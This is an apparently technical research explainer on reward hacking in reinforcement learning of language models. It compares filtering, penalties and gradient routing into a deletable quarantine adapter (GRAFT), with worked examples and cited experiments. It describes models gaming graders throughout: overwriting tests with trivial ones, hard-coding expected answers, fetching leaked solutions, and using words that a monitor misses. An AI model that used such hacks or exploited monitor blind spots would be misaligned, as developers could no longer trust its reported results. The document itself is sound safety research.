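Another reader objected to the claim that this training produced nearly as much hacking as standard training on examples that were all hacks. The standard training kept the encouraging prompt, so the model could have learned to hack only when encouraged to, which would make its hacking rate without the prompt misleadingly low. The objection to the comparison is fair, but it doesn't explain why GPT-4o hacked more than before.

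The size of the effect is not very informative for someone filtering reinforcement learning episodes, because a normal training run doesn't use a prompt that encourages hacking and then remove it. The result does suggest that a monitor should check the reasoning as well as the final code. A response that considers cheating at length and then solves the problem honestly passes an outcome-based filter and gets full reward.

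### A penalty in a large training run

At least one developer of large models, Xiaomi, uses a penalty instead of a filter. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes training two models on batches of about 25,000 episodes, with coding making up roughly two thirds of the tasks. A common hack was to find a published solution. For example, when asked to fix a bug in the software library pytest, the model installed a newer release and inspected its source code.

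Before training, Xiaomi tried to close such loopholes by removing leftover files that could reveal a solution, restricting network access, and running a separate agent to search for exploits until it could find no more. During training, a language-model grader examined groups of coding episodes that included both passes and failures. When it confirmed that an episode had relied on a leaked or external answer, the trainer set that episode's reward to zero and recomputed the group's statistics.

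This treats a confirmed hack as a failure, so the update makes it less likely. As in the group of eight, it also gives any missed hack a larger advantage than filtering would.

Xiaomi reports that confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of episodes throughout training for both models. This figure excludes hacks the grader failed to confirm, and Xiaomi does not give the grader's recall alongside it. A confirmed share of 2% would mean that 4% of episodes were hacks if the grader confirmed half of them, or 20% if it confirmed one in ten. The confirmed share could also stay low while a type of hack that the grader consistently misses became steadily more common.

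## Routing flagged episodes into parameters that are later deleted

Routing keeps a flagged episode and its reward but controls which parameters learn from it. In the forward pass, the model processes its input through every layer to produce an output. In the backward pass, the trainer works back from the output to compute the gradient used to update each parameter. Gradient routing blocks part of the gradient in the backward pass, so an episode can run through the whole model but update only some of its parameters.

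### From children's stories to reward hacking

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced the method in *Gradient Routing* (2024), including a version they call Expand, Route, Ablate. In one experiment, they wanted a 28-million-parameter model that could write children's stories but knew little about trees and forests. They added 64 neurons to each of five layers, then trained the whole model from scratch on all the stories. When a forest story contained a word typical of such stories, they routed its gradient towards the new neurons. For the most typical words, such as "tree", they also reversed the gradient in the original neurons of those layers, so that those neurons moved away from predicting the word. Finally, they deleted the new neurons and repaired the damage by training very briefly on 64 stories that didn't mention trees.

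They also tried routing in reinforcement learning, using a tiny policy that moved around a five-by-five grid with a diamond on one square and a ghost on another. They wanted the policy to seek diamonds, but reaching either square earned a reward of 1, and the trainer could see which square the policy had reached in only some episodes. The policy had two sub-networks, one for each square, and a gate that mixed their outputs. If the trainer could see the outcome, it updated only the matching sub-network and trained the gate to select it. Otherwise, it updated everything. After training, the researchers forced the gate to use only the diamond sub-network. Ward and colleagues later built GRAFT on the same principle, using the label to choose which parameters to update rather than to set the reward.

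Two projects in between contributed parts of GRAFT. Cloud and colleagues had blocked the gradient at the outputs of neurons. This also changes the gradient reaching earlier layers, and some of the weights they meant to protect can still change. Shilov and colleagues instead computed the full gradient and then set it to zero for every protected parameter. They also ran some text they knew to be harmless through the model with the removable parameters switched off, so that the rest of the model learned to work without them.

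In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) put the removable parameters in small modules that run alongside the main block of each layer. They wanted to let a developer switch off a capability, such as virology expertise, for some users and not others. They trained models with up to five billion parameters this way.

These projects trained their models from scratch. Ward and colleagues instead started from a finished language model and froze its parameters, so it couldn't learn to hack.

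### Two adapters beside each layer

Each layer of a language model contains an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block of hidden neurons that reads the layer's input x and computes an output from it. GRAFT runs both adapters alongside the frozen MLP and adds up the results:

output = MLP(x) + retained(x) + quarantine(x)

Each adapter is a small MLP. Two weight matrices are applied to the input and together determine the activations of the adapter's hidden neurons, and a third maps those activations to the adapter's output. An adapter therefore has 3 × d × n × L parameters, where d is the length of the input x, n is the number of hidden neurons per layer and L is the number of layers. For SmolLM2-135M, the model in the toy tasks, that is 3 × 576 × 16 × 30, about 0.83 million parameters per adapter. For Qwen3-8B it is 3 × 4,096 × 64 × 36, about 28.3 million. The third matrix starts at zero, so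 neither adapter affects the model's behavior when training begins.

Many developers would use LoRA adapters as the removable parameters, because they are a popular way to fine-tune a model with little compute. A LoRA adapter learns a compact correction to one of the model's existing weight matrices, without adding neurons. Ward and colleagues found that LoRA adapters separated behaviors less well than MLP adapters.

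Ward and colleagues think this is because two LoRA corrections to the same matrix W add up, giving W + Δ₁ + Δ₂. Changing a number in Δ₁ affects the output exactly as much as changing the corresponding number in Δ₂. If each correction could be any matrix, every unflagged episode would therefore change both by the same amount, and the quarantine adapter could never take more than half of what the model learned from a missed hack. Real LoRA corrections have a restricted form, so their gradients aren't identical, but Ward and colleagues expect a weaker version of the effect to build up during training.

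MLP adapters don't have this problem, because each has its own hidden neurons. The gradient for an adapter's third matrix is proportional to the activity of those neurons, so an episode that strongly activates the quarantine adapter's neurons can change that adapter more than the retained one.

### One step of training

A GRAFT training step runs as follows:

1. Sample groups of episodes on the target task with both adapters on.
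2. Sample a smaller number of anchor episodes with the quarantine adapter off.
3. Run the monitor on the target episodes.
4. Compute each target episode's advantage by subtracting the mean reward of the unflagged episodes in its group and dividing by the standard deviation of all the rewards in the group. Anchor episodes get ordinary GRPO advantages.
5. Compute the retained adapter's gradient, giving unflagged and anchor episodes a weight of 1 and flagged episodes a weight of 0.
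6. Compute the quarantine adapter's gradient, giving unflagged episodes a weight of 1 and flagged episodes a weight of 2.
7. Update both adapters with a modified version of the Adam optimizer.

If the monitor flags every episode in a group, step 4 uses the mean of the whole group instead. After the last training step, the developer deletes the quarantine adapter.

With Qwen3-8B, Ward and colleagues sampled 1,024 target episodes and 64 anchor episodes at a time. They split these into four batches, each with 256 target and 16 anchor episodes, and ran steps 5 to 7 once for each batch.

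Episodes affect each other's updates only through the mean and standard deviation in step 4. Once the trainer has computed the advantages, the loss is a sum with one term per episode. The trainer can therefore send each episode's gradient to one adapter or both without changing the other episodes' gradients.

### A banana that is "actually" or "indeed" yellow

In `object_qa`, one of the six toy tasks, the model answers short questions about everyday objects and earns 1 point for a correct answer. On questions about color, the grader also adds 0.1 points for each of the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite" that the answer contains, up to 0.3 points. Using these words is the reward hack. The monitor flags answers that contain "actually", "exactly" or "quite", but it doesn't detect "indeed".

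Suppose the question is "What color is a banana?" and the trainer samples eight answers. (Ward and colleagues used groups of 32.) Four answers say that a banana is yellow, three say that it is actually yellow, and one says that it is indeed yellow. The five unflagged answers have a mean reward of 1.02, and the standard deviation of all eight rewards is 0.05. This gives the following advantages, along with the weight that each answer's gradient gets in each adapter:

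| Answer | Count | Reward | Flagged | Advantage | Weight in retained adapter | Weight in quarantine adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "yellow" | 4 | 1.0 | No | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| "actually yellow" | 3 | 1.1 | Yes | +1.6 | 0 | +3.2 |
| "indeed yellow" | 1 | 1.1 | No | +1.6 | +1.6 | +1.6 |

The three "actually" answers change only the quarantine adapter, and the other five answers change both adapters. The plain answers are what the developer wants, but they have a negative advantage because the grader scores "indeed" slightly higher. This group therefore pushes the retained adapter away from the plain answers and towards "indeed", the hack that the monitor missed.

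### Why the reward stays the same

Under routing, "actually yellow" and "indeed yellow" both earn 1.1 points, so the reward does not favor the word that the monitor misses. Under the 10-point penalty that Ward and colleagues used as a baseline on this task, "actually yellow" earns −8.9 points while "indeed yellow" still earns 1.1.

Leaving the reward alone isn't enough to treat the two words equally, though, because routing also affects how fast the full model learns each one. This is the reason for the doubled weight in step 6. Let g_R and g_Q be the gradients of an answer's log-probability with respect to the retained and quarantine adapters. For a small step of ordinary gradient descent with learning rate η, an unflagged answer with advantage A becomes more likely by roughly:

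change in log-probability = ηA(|g_R|² + |g_Q|²)

A flagged answer doesn't update the retained adapter, so the |g_R|² term drops out. If the two gradients are equally large, the full model learns "actually" half as fast as "indeed". Over many steps, it would come to use "indeed" more often, so the monitor would act as a weak penalty. Doubling the quarantine gradient makes up for the missing term.

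This correction is exact only when both adapters respond equally strongly to the answer. That is a reasonable assumption at the start of training, because the adapters are the same size and are initialized the same way. It becomes less certain once the quarantine adapter has specialized in hacking. Ward and colleagues expect GRAFT to also work with adapters of different sizes but leave that to future work.

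### Why flagged answers don't count towards the mean

The reason is the same as for recomputing the mean after filtering. With the mean of all eight rewards (1.05) as the baseline, the advantages of the five unflagged answers would sum to −3, and the retained adapter would mostly learn to make the sampled answers less likely.

This would happen often, because a hack that training reinforces tends to get a higher reward than the average answer. Ward and colleagues found that this made the deployed model less stable. With the unflagged mean of 1.02, the five advantages sum to zero.

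In theory, subtracting a different mean changes how noisy the updates are but not what the model learns on average. This is only approximately true here, because an unflagged answer's own reward is included in the mean that the trainer subtracts from it. The other four unflagged answers average 1.0, so "indeed yellow" scores 0.1 above their mean but only 0.08 above the mean of all five. Flagged answers' rewards aren't in the mean, so their advantages don't shrink in this way.

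The effect is largest when only one answer in a group goes unflagged. That answer gets an advantage of zero, as it does under filtering, so the retained adapter learns nothing from the group.

### Keeping Adam from undoing the weights

GRAFT also needs a change to the optimizer. Adam keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient, m, and another of its squared gradient, v. It moves the parameter in proportion to m/√v. Dividing by √v keeps the steps at a similar size whether the gradients are large or small. GRAFT deliberately makes the gradients smaller in one adapter and larger in the other, and ordinary Adam would cancel much of that difference.

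Suppose the monitor flags half of the episodes, and every episode gives a gradient of 1 to one parameter in the retained adapter and one in the quarantine adapter. After routing, the average gradient is 0.5 for the retained parameter and 1.5 for the quarantine parameter, because the flagged half counts double there. Ordinary Adam divides 0.5 by 0.5 and 1.5 by 1.5, so both parameters take a step of size 1, as they would without routing. The flagged episodes would still not influence the direction in which the retained adapter moves, but it would move as far as before. Each unflagged episode, including each missed hack, would therefore have twice as much effect on it.

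Ward and colleagues solve this by computing m from the routed gradient and v from the unrouted gradient, in which every episode has a weight of 1. In the example, √v is then 1 for both parameters, so the retained parameter moves by 0.5 and the quarantine parameter by 1.5.

Ordinary Adam has the same effect on a filter. If a filter drops half of the episodes throughout training, Adam scales up the updates from the rest, so each missed hack has roughly twice as much influence as it would without the filter. This happens whether the trainer deletes the dropped episodes or masks them, so the choice between deleting and masking matters less with Adam than with plain gradient descent.

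### Anchor updates and deletion

The target episodes always run with both adapters on, so they never directly train the deployed model to work alone. Cloud and colleagues explain that this can be a problem because the removable part may have controlled the policy's behavior in some situations. After ablation, the remaining part has to handle those situations without having learned how.

Cloud and colleagues repaired their story-writing model by training it a little more after deletion. They point out that when the aim is to remove a tendency rather than an ability, further training could bring the tendency back, so this repair is riskier for a model that learned to hack. Ward and colleagues instead mix in anchor updates throughout training. The quarantine adapter is off both when the model generates an anchor episode and when the trainer computes the update, so only the retained adapter changes.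 Leaving out these updates can badly damage the deployed model's honest performance.

The anchor task should resemble the target task but ideally not allow hacking, because any hack that earned reward there would train the retained adapter directly and could become more common as training continued. For the Countdown experiment, Ward and colleagues used medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. Like Countdown, these involve writing Python, but they don't teach the arithmetic game.

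They had trouble finding a suitable anchor task for the toy tasks, so they used the target task itself with the quarantine adapter off and subtracted 2 points from each flagged answer. In `object_qa`, an anchor answer of "actually yellow" earns −0.9 points, a plain "yellow" earns 1.0 and "indeed yellow" earns 1.1. These anchor updates give the retained adapter the same incentive to say "indeed" that a penalty does. Anchor episodes made up a fifth of the total (128 of every 640). The toy experiments therefore test a mixture of routing and penalizing, with much less exposure to the penalty than the penalty baseline has.

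The quarantine adapter is simple to delete. Each adapter only adds neurons alongside an existing MLP, so a developer can merge the retained adapter into the model as a slightly wider MLP and leave the quarantine adapter out. In a supervised experiment with Qwen3-32B, Ward and colleagues instead merged both adapters and set the quarantine adapter's output weights to zero. This produced an ordinary Qwen3 model that standard software could run.

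### The same group under filtering

A filter would drop the three "actually yellow" answers from the earlier group. The mean of the remaining five is 1.02, the same as under routing. If the trainer also recomputes the standard deviation, it falls from 0.05 to 0.04. Each plain answer then has an advantage of −0.5 and "indeed yellow" has +2.0, compared with −0.4 and +1.6 under routing. Under filtering, the trainer applies these advantages to every trainable parameter.

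So both methods push the retained adapter in the same direction on this group, away from the plain answer and towards "indeed". In the first update, when neither adapter has any effect yet, the gradients from the unflagged answers are also the same under both methods. A filtered model that trains the same two adapters would differ from the routed one only in the size of the retained adapter's update and in what happens to the quarantine adapter.

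The methods diverge in later steps. Under routing, the "actually" answers have strengthened the quarantine adapter, so the full model starts using that word more often, which changes both the answers it samples and the gradients they produce. The filtered model gets no direct training on "actually", so it can learn to collect the extra 0.1 points only through "indeed". If routing protects the retained adapter from learning "indeed", it must do so through the quarantine adapter's effects on these later steps.

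Deleting the quarantine adapter also removes some of what the full model learned from "indeed yellow", even if that adapter doesn't learn hacks more readily than honest answers, because an unflagged episode updates both adapters. For the same reason, deletion removes some of what the model learned from honest answers. A filtered model keeps everything it has learned.

The choice of standard deviation can matter much more than it does in this group. Suppose one of the three flagged answers had been "actually green", which earns only 0.1 points. The filter drops that answer, so "indeed yellow" still has an advantage of +2.0. Routing includes the wrong answer when calculating the standard deviation, which rises to about 0.32, and the advantage of "indeed yellow" falls to about +0.25. Filtering then pushes the model towards the missed hack nearly eight times as strongly as routing does, even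 though the monitor flagged the same number of answers.

That difference comes from the choice of standard deviation, not from where the gradients go. A filter could also divide by the full group's standard deviation, which would give "indeed yellow" the same +0.25. The difference can also go in the other direction. In a group with one honest failure earning 0, one missed hack earning 1 and six flagged hacks earning 1, the missed hack has an advantage of 1.0 under filtering and about 1.5 under routing. Ward and colleagues don't specify which mean and standard deviation their filtering baseline uses, so part of any gap between their two methods could come from that choice.

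The group also includes a failed hack, "Actually green", with an advantage of about −2.9, which step 6 doubles to −5.8. Routing makes the quarantine adapter less likely to produce that answer, but the retained adapter learns nothing directly from it, not even that green is the wrong color. Filtering out the answer would lose that information too.

### What routing adds to the cost of training

Updating on one episode takes about as much compute as in ordinary training with the same number of adapter parameters. The main difficulty is that the trainer must treat flagged, unflagged and anchor episodes differently. A simple implementation processes each kind separately, which is inefficient when batches are small. For the toy tasks, Ward and colleagues wrote custom code that processes all three together. They expect the overhead to approach zero for large models, because memory limits already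 force trainers to process only a few episodes at a time.

Routing requires extra anchor episodes, which added about 6% to the number of episodes in the Countdown experiment and 25% in the toy tasks. The second adapter also makes the model slightly larger during training, but the developer can delete it afterwards. Sampling the target episodes and running the monitor take as much computation as they do for filtering. But a filter can skip the update for every episode it drops, which saves some computation when the monitor flags a large share of the batch.

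With GRAFT, the reward usually leveled off after about as many training steps as with ordinary reinforcement learning. On some of the toy tasks, though, the deployed model's hacking rate fell only after that point, so those runs took more computation. A developer who stops training as soon as the reward levels off may therefore delete the quarantine adapter while the retained adapter still hacks.

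## Why routing might remove hacks that nobody flagged

An unflagged hack updates the retained parameters under routing, just as it does under filtering, and in the first update its gradient is the same. The argument that routing does better is therefore about later updates. It has three premises:

1. Training on flagged hacks teaches the quarantine parameters to hack.
2. Once they have learned this, the retained parameters learn less from the hacks that the monitor misses.
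3. Deleting the quarantine parameters removes all new hacking except what the retained parameters have learned.

The first premise is well supported. In the Countdown experiment, Ward and colleagues also ran the model with only the quarantine adapter switched on, and found that by the end of training the hacking was entirely in that adapter. The third premise is almost guaranteed by GRAFT's design. GRAFT freezes the original model, so after the quarantine adapter is deleted, only the retained adapter can make the model hack more than before. Most of the doubt is about the second premise.

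What the retained parameters learn from missed hacks is roughly a product of three factors:

learning from missed hacks = number sampled × size of each update × share going to the retained parameters

Ward and colleagues propose one mechanism for reducing each factor:

| Factor | Mechanism | What it requires | Possible on a fixed dataset? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number sampled | Preempted exploration | The full model already earns the reward through flagged hacks | No |
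| Size of each update | Inoculation | The quarantine parameters already make the missed hack likely | Yes |
| Share going to the retained parameters | Absorption | The quarantine parameters contain features that the missed hack uses | Yes |

### How much the retained parameters would learn

In the toy model of filtering, the policy faces a problem it can't solve honestly, so it either hacks and gets a reward of 1 or fails and gets 0. To extend the model to routing, suppose that the log-odds of hacking are the sum of separate contributions from each adapter.

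If the full model's hacking rate rises from 2% to 98% of episodes, its log-odds of hacking rise by 7.8, from −3.9 to +3.9. At 98%, about 72% of groups of 16 episodes contain only hacks and produce no update. If training pressure stops there, the deployed model's hacking rate depends on how much of the 7.8 increase is in the retained adapter.

Suppose a monitor has 90% recall and misses hacks at random, and a missed hack updates both adapters equally. Out of ten hacks, the nine flagged ones each add two units to the quarantine adapter, and the missed one adds one unit to each adapter. The quarantine adapter gets 19 of the 20 units, and the retained adapter gets one, or 5%. The retained adapter therefore raises the log-odds of hacking by 0.39, and the deployed model hacks in about 2.9% of episodes. Without the doubled weight on flagged hacks, the retained share would be about 9%.

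This calculation ignores the failures. They are unflagged and have negative advantages, so they push both adapters away from failing, which in this model means towards hacking. Including them, with GRAFT's rule that flagged episodes don't count towards the mean, raises the retained share to about 15% and the deployed model's hacking rate to about 6%.

The result is much worse for a hack in the monitor's blind spot that shares nothing with any flagged hack. Each adapter then takes half of the rise, and the deployed model hacks about 50% of the time.

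Under filtering, the pressure to hack continues until the kept parameters have learned the hack. With 90% recall, random misses and the same learning rate as in the earlier table, the filtered model takes about 428 steps to reach a 98% hacking rate. The full model under routing reaches that rate in 78 steps, because routing doesn't slow it down. At step 78, the filtered model hacks in 4.3% of episodes, which is less than the routed model's 6% after removal. In this model, routing's advantage comes from ending the pressure early, and it appears only if training continues past about step 115, when the filtered model's rate passes 6%.

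These numbers are an illustration, not a forecast. The model leaves out honest solutions, anchor updates and interaction between the adapters. It also assumes no absorption, and its natural gradient cancels most of the effect of inoculation. The results also depend on an arbitrary stopping point. If pressure stopped at 99.8% instead of 98%, the deployed model would use the blind-spot hack 76% of the time instead of 50%.

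### Preempted exploration

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data. If it has already found a flagged hack that earns full reward, the reward gives it less incentive to find another.

Adding a second hack to the toy model shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose, as in the earlier filtering example, that the policy starts with a flagged hack in 1.8% of episodes and a blind-spot hack in 0.2%, and that the two have nothing in common. Routing leaves both rewards at 1, so in the full model both hacks grow at the same rate and their ratio stays at nine to one. When failures have fallen to 2%, the blind-spot hack is in only about 10% of episodes. After deletion, the deployed model uses it in about 9%. A model trained with filtering for the same 78 steps uses it in about 82%, because the filter removes the competing hack and leaves many failures for the blind-spot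 hack to replace.

This protection depends on which hack is more common at the start. If the blind-spot hack starts at 1.8% and the flagged one at 0.2%, the deployed model ends up using the blind-spot hack in about 47% of episodes.

Preemption fits the Countdown results well. The penalized model turned to removing the constraint check, whereas the full model learned the detectable hack (trivial tests) and none of the undetectable ones. The experiment therefore can't show whether deletion would have removed undetectable hacks.

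Ward and colleagues say preemption lowers the advantage of a missed hack because the model is already earning high rewards. GRAFT partly cancels this effect by leaving flagged hacks out of the group mean. In the earlier group with one failure, one missed hack and six flagged hacks, the missed hack has an advantage of about 1.5 under GRAFT, compared with about 0.38 under ordinary GRPO. GRAFT reduces the advantage to zero only when the unflagged episodes in the group average the same reward as the missed hack, for example when they are all successful hacks. Preemption therefore probably protects the retained adapter mainly by making missed hacks rarer.

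Preemption also protects the model only while the quarantine adapter is attached. If the developer deletes it and continues reinforcement learning with the same faulty grader, the flagged hack no longer earns the reward, and the model could discover the others.

Ward and colleagues point out that preemption can't explain all of their results. In some of the toy environments, the full model kept producing undetectable hacks throughout training, yet the deployed model still hacked less than the baselines. Preemption also can't occur in their supervised experiment, because the examples don't depend on what the model has learned.

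### Inoculation

The name comes from inoculation prompting, in which a developer instructs the model to misbehave during training and removes the instruction afterwards. The instruction already makes the bad behavior likely, so training has less to change in the model itself. Ward and colleagues suggest that the quarantine adapter can play the same role, except that the adapter learns the behavior during training.

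In the two-strategy model, when the full model hacks with probability p, the gradient of a hack's log-probability with respect to the log-odds of hacking is 1 − p. This is 0.98 when p is 2% and 0.10 when p is 90%. If flagged hacks have already raised p from 2% to 90% through the quarantine adapter, each missed hack pushes the retained adapter about a tenth as hard as it would have at the start.

On a fixed dataset, this is a clear gain, because the number of missed hacks stays the same while each one changes the retained parameters less. In reinforcement learning, however, a more likely hack also appears in more episodes. With an ordinary gradient and a fixed advantage, the average push toward the hack is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the hacking rate. This is about 0.02 at a 2% hacking rate, 0.25 at 50% and 0.02 again at 98%. The push on the retained adapter is therefore strongest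 at a 50% hacking rate, and inoculation helps only once the full model uses the missed hack most of the time.

This puts inoculation in conflict with preemption. The full model can't make the same missed hack both rare and very likely, so at most one of these mechanisms can strongly protect against it at any one time.

There is little direct evidence for inoculation in GRAFT. In the supervised experiment, GRAFT did better than a method that trains the quarantine adapter first and then freezes it. Ward and colleagues take this to suggest that inoculation by a fixed adapter isn't the whole explanation. The result doesn't show that absorption explains the rest, because an adapter that keeps learning could also inoculate better than a frozen one.

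### Absorption

Cloud and colleagues proposed absorption to explain why routing a limited set of examples seemed to localize a broader ability. In their account, routing some examples to a region of the network creates features there that are useful for a wider task. Those features also help the model predict related examples that nobody routed, which reduces its errors on them. Because the errors are smaller, training does less to build the same features in the rest of the network.

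The last two steps include what Ward and colleagues call inoculation, since a smaller error also means a smaller update. They use "absorption" more narrowly, for a change in how each update divides between the adapters.

Cloud and colleagues found a simple example of the first step in a 303-million-parameter language model. Each layer passes a long list of numbers to the next. Whenever the model had to predict the word "California", they let the gradient reach only one of those numbers in layers 6 to 18. After training, that number was most closely associated with "California", but also with "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed.

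Cloud and colleagues also found a case where absorption failed, which supports the second step. In a design called DEMix, each layer has separate modules for different kinds of text, and only one of them processes any given text. When they applied this to the forest stories, the removable module processed only the labelled ones, so its features couldn't help predict the unlabelled ones. Deleting the module removed the ability only if every forest story had a label. GRAFT keeps both adapters on for target episodes, which at least makes absorption possible.

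In an MLP adapter, absorption could work through the activity of the hidden neurons. If a missed hack activates the quarantine adapter's neurons three times as strongly as the retained adapter's, the gradient for the quarantine adapter's output weights is also three times as large. An adapter's contribution to the change in log-probability is proportional to the square of its gradient's norm, so the quarantine adapter contributes nine times as much as the retained adapter, which accounts for 10% of the change.

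Applied to the blind-spot hack in the two-strategy model, this calculation gives:

| Quarantine gradient norm ÷ retained gradient norm | Retained share of the rise | Deployed model's hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 31% | 18% |
| 2 | 20% | 9% |
| 3 | 10% | 4% |

Even a modest difference between the adapters would therefore help a lot if it lasted throughout training. But the adapters start out equal, so the difference has to build up. Adam's rescaling of small gradients would probably also weaken the effect.

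### What the gradient norms show

Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption in a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. To be able to remove the model's Spanish, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 MLP neurons in each layer for Spanish, and routed the Spanish stories to these parameters during training.

They then gave the trained model new stories in both languages without routing, as if the stories were unlabelled. For each story, they calculated the gradient norm for the removable parameters and for the rest of the model, and divided each norm by the size of the corresponding parameters. This relative norm measures how much the story would change each set of parameters in proportion to its size.

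Spanish stories mostly produced larger relative norms in the removable parameters, while English stories mostly produced larger ones in the rest of the model. The removable parameters also responded much more strongly to Spanish than to English. Shilov and colleagues interpret this as evidence that localization reinforces itself, with unlabelled Spanish stories mainly updating the parameters that already handle Spanish.

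The comparison matters most for the retained parameters, but there it was much less clear. English updates were only slightly larger than Spanish ones. If unlabelled Spanish had little effect on these parameters, we would expect a larger gap. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't fit with how well their models held up when some of the Spanish was unlabelled. They suggest that gradient norms alone may not capture what an update does, and that its direction probably matters too. Two large updates can have very different effects if one teaches the model Spanish and the other only adjusts something that both languages share.

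The test measured what an unlabelled story would do to a model that had learned from perfectly labelled data and already separated the languages well. That separation might not develop if the monitor missed examples during training. The removable parameters were also only about 3% of each layer, so a large proportional change to them can be small in absolute terms.

Ward and colleagues looked for the same pattern in exploratory runs in their toy environments. They report, without giving measurements, that the gradient norms did not separate strongly by adapter. These runs are the more relevant test for reward hacking, and the result counts against strong absorption, at least in a form that gradient norms can reveal.

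It doesn't rule out weaker absorption. The earlier table suggests that even a modest separation, with a ratio of 1.5, could cut the use of a blind-spot hack from 50% to 18%. The tasks also differ in how distinct the two kinds of text are. Spanish and English stories have few words in common, while "a banana is indeed yellow" differs from the honest answer by one word.

### Steering absorption without labels

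Ward and colleagues cite a concurrent blog post from July 2026 on whether absorption can work with no flags. If hacks strengthen whichever adapter already has suitable features, a developer might only need to give one adapter a head start.

The researcher trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with the test-overwriting loophole from *Steering RL Training*. Before training, the researcher used a small set of paired hacking and honest solutions to compute the average difference between the model's internal activations on the two kinds. Two LoRA adapters were initialized from this difference with opposite signs, so that one favored hacking and the other favored honest solutions. Every episode then updated both adapters.

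The model hacked at a rate of 0.529 with the hack-leaning adapter on and 0.195 with it off, a reduction of about 63%. The deployed model solved 17% of the problems.

A control run makes this much weaker evidence for absorption. When the researcher reversed the signs, so that the adapter marked for deletion started in the opposite direction, the deployed model still hacked at a rate of only 0.22 and solved 15% of the problems. The evaluation used 32 prompts, so the difference between 0.195 and 0.22 amounts to less than one prompt. The starting direction may have had some effect on where the model learned to hack, but most of the reduction could have come from deleting half of what the model had learned.

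The runs were also short (30 steps of about 32 episodes each), and they used LoRA adapters, which tend to separate behaviors less well. A stronger effect might appear in a larger experiment.

An earlier version of the setup gave far better results, but for the wrong reason. To save time, the researcher had added about four ready-made hacks to each batch for the first 30 steps, but no ready-made honest solutions. Routing episodes by the hacking direction reduced the deployed model's hacking rate from 0.323 to zero. A direction computed from text about vampires and werewolves did the same. Any meaningful direction could apparently separate the added text from the model's own writing, so the router didn't need to detect hacking. The later runs, including the one with the 63% reduction, used only episodes the model generated itself.

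### When the lesson doesn't carry over

The argument fails if what the quarantine parameters learn from flagged hacks doesn't carry over to unflagged ones. Inoculation works only if learning to substitute trivial tests makes the model more likely to hard-code an answer, and absorption works only if hard-coding uses some of the features that trivial tests built up. Preemption doesn't require the hacks to be similar, but it does require the flagged hack to win the competition for reward. Ward and colleagues list the lack of carry-over as one way GRAFT could leave hacking in the deployed model. It may explain why the deployed model hacked about 60% of the time in the toy addition task after they swapped the detectable and undetectable words.

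They tested how far the hacking carries over by giving the Countdown-trained models two new programming tasks, HumanEval and a hackable version of LeetCode. Both used nearly the same two-file format as Countdown, and the models had no further training. The average hacking rates were:

| Task | Before reinforcement learning | Full model | Deployed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 1.4% | 8.7% | 1.2% |
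| Hackable LeetCode | 11.5% | 39.6% | 9.9% |

On HumanEval, the full model mostly replaced the tests with trivial ones, the same hack it had learned on Countdown. On LeetCode, its usual hack was to hard-code the expected answers to the visible tests, which isn't possible on Countdown because each prompt is a single problem with no hidden tests. Hard-coding rose from 8.8% before reinforcement learning to 30.8% in the full model, then fell to 7.6% after the quarantine adapter was deleted. The adapter had evidently learned something broader than how to write a trivial test.

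Ordinary training produced a similar carry-over. The model with no intervention hard-coded answers in about 31% of LeetCode episodes, and the penalized model in about 29%. So the carry-over is probably a general feature of learning to hack in this format, with routing determining where the model stores it. The amount of carry-over also varied a lot between runs. Across the eight GRAFT seeds, the standard deviation of the full model's hacking rate was 15 percentage points on LeetCode and nearly 8 on HumanEval.

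The carry-over was also mostly limited to prompt formats like the one used in training. Ward and colleagues tried five less similar formats, and hard-coding persisted in one, where the model could see the LeetCode tests but not edit them. There the full model hacked in 40.6% of episodes, compared with 12.3% before reinforcement learning. In the other four, the full model's hacking rate stayed within about two percentage points of its original level. The quarantine adapter had learned to hack in a new way on a familiar-looking task, but mostly didn't hack when the task looked different. A developer who trains on many kinds of task at once therefore can't assume that flagging hacks in one will protect against missed hacks in another.

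## Tests on fixed datasets with labels missing at random

The simplest way to compare routing with filtering is to train on a fixed dataset and leave some of the unwanted examples unlabelled. The labels stand in for a monitor's flags. Because the examples are fixed, preempted exploration can't contribute to the result. Shilov and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of this kind, although they were trying to remove knowledge rather than reward hacking.

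### Removing Spanish from a bilingual model

Shilov and colleagues trained their 64-million-parameter story model on 466 million tokens (word fragments) of English children's stories and 718 million tokens of Spanish translations. To imitate an imperfect labeller, they left a random share of the Spanish stories unlabelled, then repeated the experiment with different shares. Filtering dropped the labelled Spanish stories, while routing confined them to the removable parameters.

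They measured how much Spanish remained by the model's loss on new Spanish stories, which is higher when the model predicts the text less well. Deleting parameters can inflate the loss because the model may then give almost no probability to some common Spanish words, a fault that is easy to repair. So before measuring, they fitted one correction for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, both for these models and for the filtered ones.

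The filtered model's Spanish loss dropped quickly once even a few Spanish stories went unlabelled. The routed model's loss dropped more slowly, and at every error rate above zero the routed model was worse at Spanish than the filtered model. With 1% of the Spanish (about 7 million tokens) unlabelled, it was almost as bad at Spanish as a model trained with a perfect filter.

The routed model's English was also slightly worse, about as good as the filtered model's after 80% of training. This could partly explain its weaker Spanish, so Shilov and colleagues also compared the two models at points in training where their English was equally good, and the routed model still knew less Spanish.

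They then asked how much Spanish an ordinary model would have to train on to match the routed model's ability in Spanish. They define leakage as this amount divided by the amount of unlabelled Spanish in the routed run. In one run with 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the routed model trained on 144 million unlabelled tokens and learned as much as an ordinary model would from 965,000, so the leakage was about 0.7%. Filtering has a leakage of 100% by definition, since a filtered model learns from unlabelled text in the ordinary way. In the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled.

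These leakage figures are probably too favorable to routing, because Shilov and colleagues calculated them without the vocabulary correction, which might have restored some of the missing Spanish. But even if the true leakage were ten times as high, it would be far below 100%.

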